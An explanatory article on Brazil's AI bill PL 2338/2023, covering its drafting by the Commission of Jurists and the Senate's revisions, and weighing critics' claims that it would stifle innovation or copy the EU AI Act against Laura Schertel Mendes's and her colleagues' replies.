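# Criticisms of Brazil's AI bill and Laura Schertel Mendes's replies

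## The bill, its drafters and its critics

PL 2338/2023 is the main bill on artificial intelligence before Brazil's National Congress. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it in May 2023, and the Senate passed a heavily rewritten version on 10 December 2024. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, has had the bill since March 2025 and has not yet voted on it. The bill would give people rights when an AI system makes or influences a decision about them. Companies and public bodies that build or use AI would have more duties the greater the risk, and regulators would enforce those duties.

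Pacheco took his text from the Commission of Jurists, a group of legal experts that the Senate set up in 2022. Its rapporteur, the member responsible for the report and the draft, was the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes. She and other members have since defended their work against criticism from industry groups, other academics and some legislators. The text kept changing during the debate, so a criticism that was fair in 2023 may not apply to the December 2024 version.

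Mendes teaches at the University of Brasília and at the Brazilian Institute for Development, Education and Research (IDP), where she directs a centre on the internet, law and society. Stanford HAI's *Laura Schertel Mendes*, a short biography, also lists a doctorate from the Humboldt University in Berlin, a visiting post in Frankfurt and a seat on Brazil's National Data Protection and Privacy Council. By October 2023 she was chairing the digital law commission of the Brazilian bar association's federal council.

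### The Commission of Jurists

Brazil's Chamber of Deputies had passed an AI bill before the commission existed. PL 21/2020, by the deputy Eduardo Bismarck, was short and consisted mostly of principles. The debate on it ran from April 2020 to September 2021, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright in Brazil in 2025* (2025). Senators then worried, according to The Brazilian Report (2023), that the bill was moving too fast and was not robust enough for the problems AI raised, and they asked outside experts to draft a replacement. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission. It worked through 2022 and delivered a report and a complete draft that December, within weeks of ChatGPT's release.

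Five members of the commission explained the draft to a Senate committee on 17 October 2023, according to the official transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2023). Fabrício da Mota Alves, a member of the data protection council who had worked on Brazil's data protection law as an adviser, recalled public hearings and an international seminar. He told the senators that the commission had listened to many sectors but had not taken up every interest or view. He thought that was chiefly a job for the two houses of Congress.

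Mendes and Alves spoke alongside three colleagues. Bruno Bioni founded and directs Data Privacy Brasil, a data protection organisation. Thiago Sombra teaches law at the University of Brasília. Juliano Maranhão is at the University of São Paulo and also directs Legal Grounds, an institute with a forum on responsible AI for companies and public bodies that use AI heavily. Maranhão spent his ten minutes on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, and on what they would mean for a bill drafted before most people had used one. The legal scholar Mariana Valente also sat on the commission but did not speak that day.

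Several of these people came from data protection, and they took their favourite precedent from that field. Bioni pointed to the General Data Protection Law, which Brazil adopted in 2018. He said that work on the law progressed once everyone had agreed to start from one imperfect bill and refine it. He wanted the commission's draft to be that starting point for AI.

Alves objected to treating PL 21/2020, the Chamber's bill, and the commission's draft as rivals. He argued that the commission had worked from the Chamber's text and improved it, and that its draft had principles too. The Kluwer post says the Senate "summarily discarded" the earlier bill. That is the more accurate account of the outcome, since the Senate shelved PL 21/2020 on the day it passed its own bill. Alves is partly right about the content. The commission kept the idea of governing principles but added enforceable rights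 and duties, and most of the dispute is about those additions.

### The design as Mendes presented it

Mendes began her presentation by telling the senators that people design and operate AI systems and that, "like us, these systems fail", so the law has to provide ways to correct their errors. She mentioned Amazon's experiment with automated hiring, which favoured men because the company's past hiring had. As a harsher example, she cited a survey by the researcher Pablo Nunes in which 90% of the people arrested in Brazil through facial recognition were Black. She argued that a country with structural racism should not use systems that made it worse.

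She then divided the bill, meaning the 2023 text, into three parts.

Principles and rights come first. The principles include non-discrimination, transparency, reliability, due process and effective human oversight, and responsibility must always fall on a person or a company, never on the AI system. People affected by a system have the right to know that they are dealing with a machine, to receive an explanation of the criteria it used to assess them, to contest a decision with significant legal effects, and to ask for human involvement. Mendes also listed rights to non-discrimination, privacy and data protection.

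The second part sorts AI systems by risk. A spam filter can do far less damage than facial recognition that may put someone in prison. Article 17 of the 2023 text therefore lists high-risk systems, those used for purposes likely to affect people seriously. Those responsible for these systems must keep documentation, test for accuracy and robustness, manage their data and make explanations possible. They must also carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, a documented study of the risks to people's rights and the measures taken against those risks.

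Bioni said that some uses, such as manipulating people's thinking, sit above the high-risk tier because the drafters regarded the risk as non-negotiable. He added that the category depends more on the use than on the technique. Screening job applicants calls for greater care than running a website's chatbot, even if much the same model does both. The list can be revised, and Bioni stressed that industry, civil society and academics must have a say when the authority reclassifies a risk.

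Mendes called the result a combination of two regulatory models, one based on rights and one based on risk. A risk-based law sets how much a system's operator must do to prevent harm, while a rights-based law sets what an affected person can demand. In credit scoring, for example, the lender would have to document and test its system before anyone complained, and a rejected applicant could still ask why and challenge the answer. Mendes defended the risk-based part on the practical ground that systems differ too much for one set of rules. She defended the rights-based part on the ground that errors can change a person's opportunities or liberty, so people must be able to understand how a system assessed them. Bioni argued that a principle of non-discrimination would achieve nothing without rights to explanation and transparency, or impact assessments, to put it into practice.

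Oversight is the third part. Mendes described a hybrid system in which one authority coordinates the application of the law and existing sector regulators take part. In her view, the rules would not be harmonised without a central authority, which in turn could not do the job without the sector regulators. Bioni called it a trap to treat a coordinating authority and decentralised regulation as alternatives, because the authority would set common minimum standards on which each sector could build. The 2023 text left the choice of that authority for later. The Senate text gives the role to the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, and joins it with the sector regulators in a national system for AI governance, the SIA. The bill also provides for regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials in which a firm may test a product under relaxed rules.

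She did not discuss the rules on compensation in her ten minutes, and they became one of the most disputed parts of the bill. Two legal terms are relevant to those rules. Strict liability means that a defendant must compensate for harm even if nobody proves it was at fault. Presumed fault means that the defendant must pay unless it proves it was not at fault.

### The successive texts

A temporary Senate committee considered the commission's draft together with rival bills. It had at most 120 days to finish but took well over a year. Its rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, repeatedly used substitutes, which replace a bill's entire text.

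At the October 2023 hearing, Gomes told the commission's members that he had heard plenty of alarm about their report, but nobody had come to him with a specific point to change. One person, he said, had spent five minutes complaining to him and could not name a solution. Specific proposals soon followed, and senators had filed more than 240 amendments by the final vote.

DataGuidance's *Brazil* (2023) covers the bill's arrival in the Senate, and KLA Advogados' *Senate Commission Presents Substitute For Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) describes the first substitute. The Senado Federal's file, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, lists the later steps up to the bill's transfer to the Chamber.

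| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2021 | End of the Chamber's debate on PL 21/2020, which it passes |
| December 2022 | The Commission of Jurists delivers its draft |
| May 2023 | Pacheco introduces the draft as PL 2338/2023 (the 2023 text) |
| Spring 2024 | First Senate substitute, open to comments until 9 May |
| 4 July 2024 | Gomes reads out a revised substitute; five days later the committee postpones its vote |
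| 28 November 2024 | Another revision |
| 3 December 2024 | Another revision |
| 5 December 2024 | Final revision, which the committee approves the same day |
| 10 December 2024 | The full Senate passes the bill (the Senate text) |
| 17 March 2025 | The Senate sends the bill to the Chamber |
| 20 May 2025 | The Chamber sets up a special committee |

The last three revisions came within eight days. In July 2024 Gomes accepted 21 amendments in full and 20 in part; by 5 December he had accepted 27 in full and nearly 60 in part. These counts are only a rough measure of how far he moved, since they do not show how much any one amendment mattered, but he accepted enough changes that an objection from the summer of 2024 may not apply to the text that passed. On the Senate floor, however, he recommended rejecting every amendment that its author had not withdrawn, and the text passed with one change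 of wording. Four senators recorded their opposition: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta.

The Senate text is a different kind of law from the one the Chamber passed three years earlier. Its copyright chapter would require providers of commercial AI systems to pay for the protected works they use. Fines can reach R$50 million, or about $8.9 million according to The Rio Times. The senators left social media algorithms off the high-risk list, which caused controversy at the time, according to Brownpipe's *Senado aprova marco regulatório para inteligência artificial no Brasil*.

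Because the Senate passed its own bill instead of amending PL 21/2020, the Chamber now acts as the reviewing house under Article 65 of the Constitution. If the Chamber changes the text, the bill goes back to the Senate, which decides whether to accept the changes.

### In the Chamber

Luisa Canziani chairs the Chamber's special committee and Aguinaldo Ribeiro is its rapporteur. The committee had ten plenary sessions to give its opinion, according to Brownpipe's *Comissão da Câmara avança na regulamentação da inteligência artificial*. It was still working a year later. In early June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, announced that he would try to hold a committee vote by 9 June and a plenary vote by the end of the month, as PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026) reported on 8 June.

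A day later, on 9 June, Motta put off the vote because the Chamber was still writing its text and he wanted to talk to the Senate first, Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. That was a sensible precaution, since the Senate has the last word. By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October general elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

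The bill has still not moved, although the elections ended with a runoff on 25 October. On 1 October, the Chamber was discussing it along with 37 attached proposals, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026) still placed it there on 5 November, and there is no sign of a vote since. In early December, the Chamber passed a separate technology bill on special antitrust rules for companies such as Meta and Amazon, as The Rio Times reported in *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill* (2026). The Senate text remains the latest version of PL 2338/2023 that either house has adopted.

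### The critics

The best-organised opposition came from business. Technology companies had fought an earlier bill on online disinformation partly in their own names, but on AI they worked through associations, law firms and lobbying groups, as the Rainforest Journalism Fund reported. ABES, the association of Brazilian software companies, joined other bodies in warning that the copyright rules could make AI development in Brazil unfeasible. The National Confederation of Industry sent a lawyer to a Senate hearing on self-regulation in September 2024, where representatives of two Washington policy organisations also spoke. Lawyers and academics often objected to vague definitions, overly strict liability rules and too much borrowing from European law. In the Senate, Marcos Pontes, a former astronaut, proposed an alternative text out of concern that the bill would harm innovation, and Marcos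 Rogério asked the committee to postpone its debate and vote. Consumer and digital-rights groups, by contrast, called the bill too weak.

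## Whether the bill would hold back innovation

The economic objection to the bill is that the fixed costs of compliance would burden startups more than large companies. Documenting a system, testing it and writing an algorithmic impact assessment takes much the same work for fifty customers as for five million. A large company spreads the expense over its sales, while a startup pays for it with money it would otherwise spend on engineers. If the expense is high enough, some founders will move abroad or never start a company, and investors will go elsewhere. Brazilian customers will then buy from the large foreign firms that could afford to comply.

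The argument may fail for several reasons. The costs may be low or fall on only a few kinds of product, the law may exempt small firms, and large firms may come to dominate the market whatever Congress does. The strength of the argument therefore depends largely on which version of the bill a critic read and what they knew about costs.

### The objection from 2023 to 2025

Pedro Ramos, a lawyer with technology clients, made the point about market concentration soon after the Senate created its temporary committee in August 2023. In RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil*, he called the 2023 text the most complete of the four bills then before the Senate and praised the commission's technical work. But he thought the drafters had overcorrected for the vagueness of the earlier bills. He wrote, without giving figures, that many specific duties and heavy fines would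 not necessarily reduce the risks and might even strengthen the largest companies, which have more resources for compliance.

On 7 November 2023, the software association ABES and a dozen other organisations signed an open letter about the same text, the *Carta aberta da Coalizão pela Inovação & Responsabilidade em Inteligência Artificial* (2023). The coalition warned that the liability rules and penalties would make Brazil one of the strictest countries in the world and could drive research away. It gave estimates that generative AI might add about 1.5 percentage points to Brazil's productivity over ten years and $7 trillion to the world economy, but these do not measure how much of that value would be lost under the bill. The coalition also noted that none of the seven leading countries in AI investment and innovation belonged to the European Union. That ranking cannot show the effect of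 the EU AI Act, which the EU was still negotiating at the time.

The coalition's letter only partly answered Gomes's complaint, three weeks earlier, that critics brought him nothing specific. It ended with eight requests, none of which included new wording for an article. Most were to wait for international talks and technical standards, to keep discussing the text or to favour sector-by-sector rules. The one substantial request was for a regulatory impact analysis, which could have supplied the missing cost figures.

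At a hearing on 1 July 2024, critics addressed particular articles of Gomes's draft, according to the Senado Federal transcript. Mateus Costa-Ribeiro, founder of the startup Talisman, objected that Article 12 required a preliminary assessment of every model, even one that tells cats from dogs. He read Article 15 as allowing regulators to treat almost any widely used system as high-risk. He also said that engineers would have to spend at least 30% of their time explaining their work. None of the other critics came as close to estimating the burden of compliance, but he gave no source for the figure.

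Rodrigo Scotti spoke for Abria, an AI association with a community of more than 650 companies. He said that only multinationals and other big players would have the time and money to meet the governance duties, and he cited a count that found more duties in the Brazilian draft than in the European law. Jefferson de Oliveira Gomes, representing the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), called Brazil by far the most restrictive of 37 countries and said the draft would block the industrial projects on his slides. The draft banned some uses outright but imposed only duties on most systems. Those duties would block a factory's project only if the factory could not afford to meet them, and Gomes gave no cost figures to show this.

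Scotti and Costa-Ribeiro both expected the bill to help foreign firms. Scotti thought they could comply more easily. Costa-Ribeiro thought they would escape the rules, because his main competitor, the American company Harvey, sells to Brazilian businesses without employing anyone in Brazil. Lighter duties for small firms would address Scotti's concern, while Costa-Ribeiro's would require better enforcement against foreign suppliers. Costa-Ribeiro also feared that Brazilians would lose access to the best models, and recalled that Google had released Gemini in Brazil six months later than in the United States. Brazil had no AI law at the time, so the delay is weak evidence of what one would do.

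Two business groups have repeated the objection against later versions of the bill. ABIACOM, an association for AI and online commerce, sent Congress an open letter whose article numbers match the Senate text. E-Commerce Update's *Artificial Intelligence regulation project should harm SMEs and startups, according to ABIACOM* reported that the association called the cost of independent audits, risk assessments and reliability tests prohibitive for small companies. Its president, Fernando Mansano, predicted an "involuntary market reserve" for large international corporations. He also said that most companies rent AI through an online connection to someone else's model and cannot explain how it works because they have never seen inside it.

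CNI returned to the subject in August 2025 in slides for the Chamber. In *Considerações competitividade e ecossistema*, Pastl Pontes (2025) listed higher costs, capital flight, a brain drain and technological delay among the consequences of the Senate text, and called the burden on startups disproportionate. The slides contain no figures for these claims, but they include usable proposals, including limiting duties to high-risk and prohibited uses, requiring fewer impact assessments and offering incentives to small firms.

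Industry has also made a more moderate version of this argument. Think Tank ABES's *Os cinco pontos de atenção que devem ser considerados na prática* accepts that documentation takes money and staff that very small businesses often lack, but suggests spreading the cost along the supply chain. It also acknowledges that transparency could make customers trust small firms' products more.

The claim about concentration is harder to judge, because AI markets also concentrate for other reasons. In a note on Gomes's first substitute, ITS Rio (2024), a technology policy institute, pointed to large companies buying or taking control of new entrants, and wanted competitiveness to be one of the law's main themes. Brasil de Fato reported that Google and Meta also resisted the bill before the Senate vote. Their resistance is some evidence against the claim that compliance costs would concentrate the market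 in their hands, but it is not conclusive, since a company may prefer no duties at all to duties that hurt its rivals more.

### Pontes's alternative

In late 2023, Senator Marcos Pontes tried to remove the burden by filing Amendment No. 1, a replacement text based on principles. As he described it at the July 2024 hearing, a committee of regulators, companies, academics and civil society would keep tables of risks and update them as the technology changed. The data protection authority would coordinate, and each sector would apply the principles in its own field. Pontes, who had spent thirty years investigating and preventing air accidents, compared fearful regulation to preventing crashes by keeping every plane in the hangar.

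Mendes and the legal scholar Beatriz Kira replied directly to this text in *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence* (2023). They called it a "setback" because it eliminated the chapters on affected people's rights and on governance, along with algorithmic impact assessments, which they regarded as the foundation of any risk-based approach. They also thought that Pontes had separated innovation from human rights, when Brazil needed rules that brought constitutional values into automated decisions.

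Pontes maintained that his text still protected people against discrimination and unethical uses. Under it, a company could classify its product from the committee's table, and an auditor could check later, but without an impact assessment nobody would have to write down beforehand how the product might harm the people it was used to evaluate. Pontes had the stronger argument on cost, since dropping the assessments would save companies money, and Mendes and Kira did not discuss how much. He also gave Gomes's draft credit, saying in July 2024 that it did more than his own amendment to promote AI development and sandboxes.

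### The replies on certainty and trust

Mendes did not address compliance costs in her October 2023 presentation. Her fullest reply came in a July 2025 newspaper article about the Senate text, written with Bruno Bioni and Virgilio Almeida, a former federal secretary for information technology policy. In *Brasil não deve copiar Europa ou Texas para regular IA*, Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025) rejected the idea that regulation kills innovation. They argued that the bill would encourage responsible innovation by giving companies legal certainty, provided that the government also funded science and technology.

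Legal certainty has economic value because investors can estimate the cost of a known duty more easily than they can predict how a judge will view an unregulated product. But the bill provides that certainty only if companies can tell which duties apply to them, and the drafters also wanted the risk categories to be revisable. At the July 2024 hearing, the lawyer Patricia Peck pointed out that a regulator might move a company's system into a stricter class, or even the prohibited one, before the company had recovered its investment. Pontes's tables would have had the same drawback, since his committee was supposed to keep changing them.

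The three authors also expected the cost of the law to fall over time, because it relies on existing sector regulators and on what they called "ex post" regulation of particular uses. The Senate text is only partly ex post, however. Article 26 requires an impact assessment before a high-risk system reaches the market, and updates for as long as the system is in use. A startup in a high-risk field would therefore have to pay for the first assessment before it had any revenue from the product, and then pay for the updates.

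Bioni had made a different argument in October 2023, about demand. According to the Senado Federal transcript, he told the senators that innovation is more like a marathon than a 100-metre sprint. Without basic guarantees, he argued, people would lose trust in economic exchanges and in AI itself, and would be slower to adopt it. Greater trust could offset some of the compliance costs, since a clinic or a bank may be more willing to buy from a supplier that must meet a legal standard. Bioni gave the senators no data on the size of this effect.

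Thiago Sombra responded to the concern about regulatory burden by describing the 2023 text as co-regulation, in which the law sets rights and general requirements and companies work out much of the technical detail. His main example was the impact assessment, which he presented as the developer's own judgement of its product. An assessment by a firm's own staff should cost less than the independent audits that worried ABIACOM. Sombra also cited a Fundação Getulio Vargas study estimating that AI could add up to 6.5% to Brazil's GDP, or more than R$432 billion, by 2035. Neither this figure nor the coalition's $7 trillion measures the cost of regulation.

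### What the drafters left out

Juliano Maranhão made the most important concession at the same hearing when he said that neither bill addressed the institutional obstacles already holding back investment in Brazil. Supporters of PL 21/2020, he noted, argued that the commission's detailed rules would deter investment, while supporters of the commission's draft argued that vague principles would. The commission had discussed the institutional obstacles and considered rules on them, but left those rules out of its draft.

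He thought the omission mattered more after ChatGPT. Developing a large foundation model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so Brazil had to decide whether it wanted to build such models or only apply other people's. He saw an opening in Portuguese-language models. His proposals included:

- more flexible public procurement, so that government bodies could buy custom systems instead of building them in-house
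- money from the national science and technology fund for computing capacity, datasets and training specialists
- easier cooperation between public universities and industry, for which he cited Germany
- investment in small and medium-sized firms, and broader rules on sandboxes, which the 2023 text already covered in Article 38

Sombra, another member, conceded that the draft was a first step that still had to win acceptance from business. He also mentioned a perception that startups and developers did not yet know its likely impact in any depth. Scotti later cited a survey of Brazilian startups, conducted with Abria's help, that supports this perception: only 14% of entrepreneurs were aware of the issues under debate. Mendes and Kira hoped that Gomes would add rules on generative AI, a more detailed risk classification and specifics on how people could exercise their rights.

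Gomes's drafts filled part of the gap that Maranhão described, but the 2025 article shows that Mendes and Bioni thought some of it remained. They and Almeida asked the Chamber to add shared data spaces for training AI, funds for digital literacy and for licensing protected works, and support for open systems and public-interest projects. They also wanted Cade, the competition authority, to have a stronger role against monopolistic practices, which would address the concentration problem through competition law and leave the duties in place.

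The Chamber seems to be handling investment in a separate bill. In June, Sobreira (2026), in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*, reported that Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the Chamber's rapporteur for the AI bill, wanted priority for a bill on data centre incentives and ruled out putting them in the AI bill. Ribeiro was also rapporteur of the data centre bill, whose tax breaks were originally estimated to cost R$7.2 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to Prado (2026), in *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs*. The same article, which is critical of Ribeiro, says that he favours looser obligations on AI. Data centres would meet only some of Maranhão's wishes. Bioni, Mendes and Almeida had already criticised a state law in Goiás for trying to attract data centres without clearly reserving computing capacity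 for Brazilian companies and universities.

### Two systems under the Senate text

The 2025 article illustrates the dispute by comparing a system that controls irrigation and fertiliser on a farm with one that decides who gets social assistance.

An irrigation system that reads soil sensors and opens valves makes no decisions about people, and according to the article it would need neither explainability nor an impact assessment. Its supplier would still have to check that the product is not on the high-risk list, and would be liable for the damage if the system flooded a neighbour's field. CNI objects to the law covering low-risk systems at all, but the extra work for this product looks small.

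Suppose a town hall buys software that ranks families applying for a cash benefit. The bill classifies deciding eligibility for essential public services as a high-risk use, so the software needs documentation, testing and an impact assessment that is kept up to date. A family that the system turns down can ask for an explanation, contest the result and have a person review it. All this takes staff time at the town hall and at the supplier.

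The comparison is a good answer to the criticism that the bill treats all AI alike, but it doesn't adequately address the worry about small firms, because the duties depend on how the AI is used and not on the size of the company. A five-person supplier of the benefits software would face much the same assessment as a multinational. The farming example is also an easy case. Scotti had complained that the mid-2024 draft would classify pesticide spraying by drones as high-risk, so a single farm could have both low-risk and high-risk equipment.

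Ignoring a firm's size makes sense because a family that wrongly loses its benefit is harmed just as much when the faulty software comes from a startup. Relief for small firms therefore has to keep the checks in place while making them less expensive.

### Relief for small firms and research

Under Articles 55 to 57 of the Senate text, the ANPD and the sector regulators must promote and authorise regulatory sandboxes. A startup in a sandbox can learn what the regulator expects before it spends money on full compliance. This helps most at the beginning, because the ordinary duties and their recurring costs return once the product leaves the trial.

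Articles 67 and 73 of the bill, which provide relief for startups and research, have played little part in the debate. Bioni, Mendes and Almeida did not cite either article, although such relief would be their most direct answer to concerns about small firms. CNI did not cite them in its slides either. Mansano warned of what would happen "without differentiated treatment for startups and SMEs" but did not discuss either article.

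How much any relief would help depends on its form. A shorter assessment or a ready-made template would cut the fixed cost directly. Priority access to a sandbox or to public funds would help a firm bear that cost without reducing it. If the bill leaves regulators to set lighter requirements later, a founder cannot budget for them until the rules exist. Research is easier to deal with, because a laboratory that has not released a system to the public affects few people outside it. The difficulty comes when a research project becomes a product.

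### Costs and the Pix comparison

Estimating the total burden requires knowing how many companies build AI systems, what share of those systems is high-risk, and how much compliance costs each company. Participants in the debate have supplied only the first number. A May 2026 opinion piece in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) put the number of Brazilian startups with AI as their central technology at about 1,400. Costa-Ribeiro's 30% could have served as an estimate of the cost per company if he had said which tasks it covered and how he measured them. The bill's defenders have not offered a competing figure, so their prediction of falling costs is no better supported than CNI's prediction of capital flight.

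The bill's defenders rely on precedents. Data Privacy Brasil, Bioni's organisation, argued in *Regulation Won't Hold Back AI Innovation in Brazil* that the consumer code and the data protection law had not harmed the market economy, and that health care, aviation and finance innovate under heavy regulation. These cases refute the claim that regulation always kills innovation, but they are weaker evidence about who gets to innovate. Civil aviation is full of new technology, yet a few very large manufacturers build nearly all the airliners, which is close to what Ramos feared for AI.

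The favourite precedent is Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. The 2025 article attributes it to a strong regulatory environment and cooperation between the Central Bank and financial institutions, and says the bill's co-regulation and sandboxes follow the same logic. Pix does show that a Brazilian regulator can lead a successful innovation and involve private companies in its design.

But the Central Bank did much more than regulate. It created Pix, runs the infrastructure and required the larger institutions to join, so smaller payment companies could connect to a network that already had customers. The AI bill would not have the ANPD build anything comparable. It would mostly impose duties on systems that companies in dozens of industries develop at their own expense. Pix is therefore weak evidence that companies could meet those duties cheaply. It is much better evidence for public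 investment in shared infrastructure, such as the computing capacity and datasets that Maranhão wanted and the commission left out.

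## Whether the bill copies the European AI Act

Pedro Ramos's worry about market concentration was part of a wider complaint that the Commission of Jurists had taken its model from Europe. People who call the bill a copy may mean only that it borrows the structure of the European Union's 2024 AI Act, which sets duties according to a system's risk. They may also mean that the drafters ignored Brazilian conditions, or that Brazil will inherit the European law's faults. These last two charges are more serious than the first, which is easy to show but isn't much of an objection by itself, because legislators often borrow from each other.

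### Ramos and the critics of 2023

Ramos made all three in his 2023 article on RedeGN. He called the model in the 2023 text extremely similar to the European one and saw little thought about how it would work in Brazil. He asked whether Congress would write a coherent and original framework or once again improvise a way to "tropicalise" a European experience. He regarded the EU's actions against large technology companies partly as geopolitics. He warned that Brazil might merely watch the technological revolution in the United States and China while serving as a guinea pig for untested rules. That was a fair point in August 2023, when the EU had not yet adopted its law.

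He also argued that a list of high-risk uses written into the law would soon be out of date. A powerful central regulator, he said, would be easier to capture and could displace the prosecutors and courts that might apply the law in places far from the main centres of power. His criticism of the list was weaker, since the 2023 text allowed the authority to revise it.

Ramos recommended that Brazil approach foreign law through "anthropophagy", an idea from Brazilian modernism that means swallowing foreign influences and making something of your own from them. He wrote that the Senate should hear from industries such as farming, aerospace and oil, and from countries such as India, Indonesia and Nigeria. It should also let the public comment article by article, as Brazilians had done on the Marco Civil, the country's 2014 internet law.

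Rodrigo Badaró, a member of the national council that oversees public prosecutors, argued that Brazil's ethical values differed from Europe's. At a hearing recorded in Senado Federal's *11ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), he said that Europeans might lack technological and military power but had an "absurd" capacity to impose their morals. He also wondered whether it would be better to wait for harm before legislating. He did not name a provision that imposed a foreign value.

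Badaró praised another speaker, Fernanda Rodrigues of the research institute Iris, for drawing attention to what is distinctive about Brazil. But Rodrigues wanted the law to be stricter, not lighter, because of the country's history of slavery and the racism in its criminal justice system. She wanted it to ban predictive policing and facial recognition in public spaces.

Ana Carla Bliacheriene, a professor at the University of São Paulo, told the same hearing that parts of the bill read like the chapter missing from the General Data Protection Law. Brazil modelled that law on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so her complaint suggests that European rules also influenced the bill indirectly, though she did not accuse the drafters of copying Europe.

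Marcela Mattiuzzo, speaking for the competition law institute Ibrac, thought that no other country had created specific rights for people affected by AI, as the bill did. She objected that it gave the same rights at every level of risk without explaining how to adapt them. She had no stake in defending the drafters' originality, so her testimony is useful evidence that they didn't simply copy.

### Mendes, Valente and Brazilian conditions

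Mendes replied to the general charge of copying, without naming Ramos, in a December 2023 article with Beatriz Kira. They accepted that the bill "mirrors the EU AI Act in many aspects". Both texts used a broad definition of AI from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Both also set duties according to risk, listed similar high-risk uses, and prohibited practices such as social scoring, in which an authority rates people on their behaviour.

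They still denied that the bill was a legal transplant or merely a product of the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to spread abroad. Their main evidence was the bill's chapter on rights, which provides for judicial and administrative enforcement, and its rules on civil liability. They said Brazil's inequalities made these provisions necessary, mentioning that Black women have the lowest incomes and that police brutality falls disproportionately on Black people.

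At the October hearing, Estela Aranha, another member of the commission, gave a better reason than inequality for including new rights in the bill. Inequality explains why people might need protection, but not why that protection should take the form of new rights. According to Senado Federal, she said the EU could leave rights out of its AI law because the GDPR already contained many of them, including human review. Brazil had no such base. On her account, copying the AI Act alone would have brought over only half of the European system.

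Aranha overstated the gap somewhat. Brazilians can already bring claims under their own data protection law, and the EU later added to the final Act a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions. Still, she identified a good reason to depart from the European text by comparing the two legal systems.

At an event in May 2023, Mariana Valente described what the commission had drawn from Brazilian experience. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Brazil* reports that the commission took the risk-based approach from the EU and merged it with a Brazilian tradition of building regulation around individual and collective rights. It also mentions an algorithm that assessed requests for emergency aid during the pandemic. Many vulnerable people were refused because of incorrect data. The 2023 text therefore placed extra duties on public bodies,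 including public participation in decisions to adopt such systems.

The commission also discussed a complete ban on police use of facial recognition in public spaces. It settled on a moratorium, under which the police would need a specific law before using the technology. This was a compromise on the problem Mendes had used as her harshest example. Civil society groups had criticised the commission for its lack of racial and regional diversity. The drafters considered Brazilian conditions, but they may not have heard from enough of the people who lived under them.

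Mendes and Kira noted another difference between the EU and Brazil. The EU had decided not to treat social media recommendation systems as high-risk because its Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, already covered their dangers. Brazil had no comparable law, and its own platform bill was stalled. When the senators left social media algorithms off the high-risk list, they matched the European AI Act but lacked the platform law that justified the EU's choice.

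### The two laws side by side

Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil’s AI Act*, a law firm's comparison from March 2026, calls the bill an experiment in "regulatory transfer" but regards its rights chapter as a real departure. The main similarities and differences are these:

| Subject | EU AI Act | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Prohibited uses, high-risk uses and lighter transparency duties | Much the same |
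| Prohibited uses | Social scoring, subliminal manipulation and, with exceptions, live biometric surveillance | Social scoring, subliminal manipulation and, with exceptions, facial recognition for public security; also autonomous weapons |
| Credit scoring | High-risk | Not on the high-risk list |
| Individual rights | A few; data protection law supplies most | A separate chapter |
| Oversight | National authorities and a European AI Office | The ANPD together with sector regulators |
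| Compensation for harm | No chapter | A chapter on civil liability |
| Largest fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | R$50 million or 2% of revenue in Brazil |

The bill's risk tiers and most of its prohibitions clearly follow the European design. Tersandro Vilela, writing in the newspaper BSB Capital, also lists crime prediction among the banned uses, which the European law bans more narrowly. Brazil added the ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention.

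The rights chapter is the best support for Mendes's claim that the bill is original, and the Senate improved it. Under the Senate text, everyone has rights to information, privacy and non-discrimination, regardless of the type of system. The rights to an explanation, to contest a decision and to human oversight apply to high-risk systems. This largely answers Mattiuzzo's objection that the 2023 text did not match rights to levels of risk.

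Some of the differences make the Brazilian bill more lenient than the European Act. Its maximum fines are much lower, and lenders' scoring systems would not be subject to the high-risk duties that apply to them in Europe. An objection that the EU went too far therefore may not apply to every part of the Brazilian bill.

Brazilian conditions matter most in oversight. Bioni, Mendes and Almeida described the European model as centralised, with an AI Office in Brussels and, in Spain, a new AI agency. They contrasted this with the SIA, which would also have a panel of scientists and a committee with members from industry, universities and civil society. This partly answers Ramos's complaint about central power. But the contrast with Europe is smaller than they suggested, because European financial supervisors, health authorities and labour inspectorates are also taking on AI oversight, as Barbieri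 Advogados point out.

The more important difference is that European governments can build on data protection authorities with long enforcement records, while Brazil's authority, the ANPD, began work in 2020 and issued its first significant sanction in 2023. Barbieri Advogados think that serious enforcement of an AI law might not begin until 2030 or later if it follows the same path. The Senate may also have lacked the power to give the ANPD its new role, because only the executive can propose laws that create or expand certain administrative structures. The government sent Congress a separate bill in December 2025 to fix this. A European design that depends on strong regulators could therefore work worse in Brazil, which is a more concrete worry than Badaró's about moral imposition. Using established sector regulators helps only in sectors that have a capable one.

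### The reply of July 2025

Mendes rejected the comparison more firmly in a newspaper article with Bioni and Almeida. They wrote that the Senate text was "in no way" a copy of the European law, and that critics therefore could not simply reuse objections to one against the other. They said the bill had undergone a metamorphosis, with four substitute texts after a series of public hearings.

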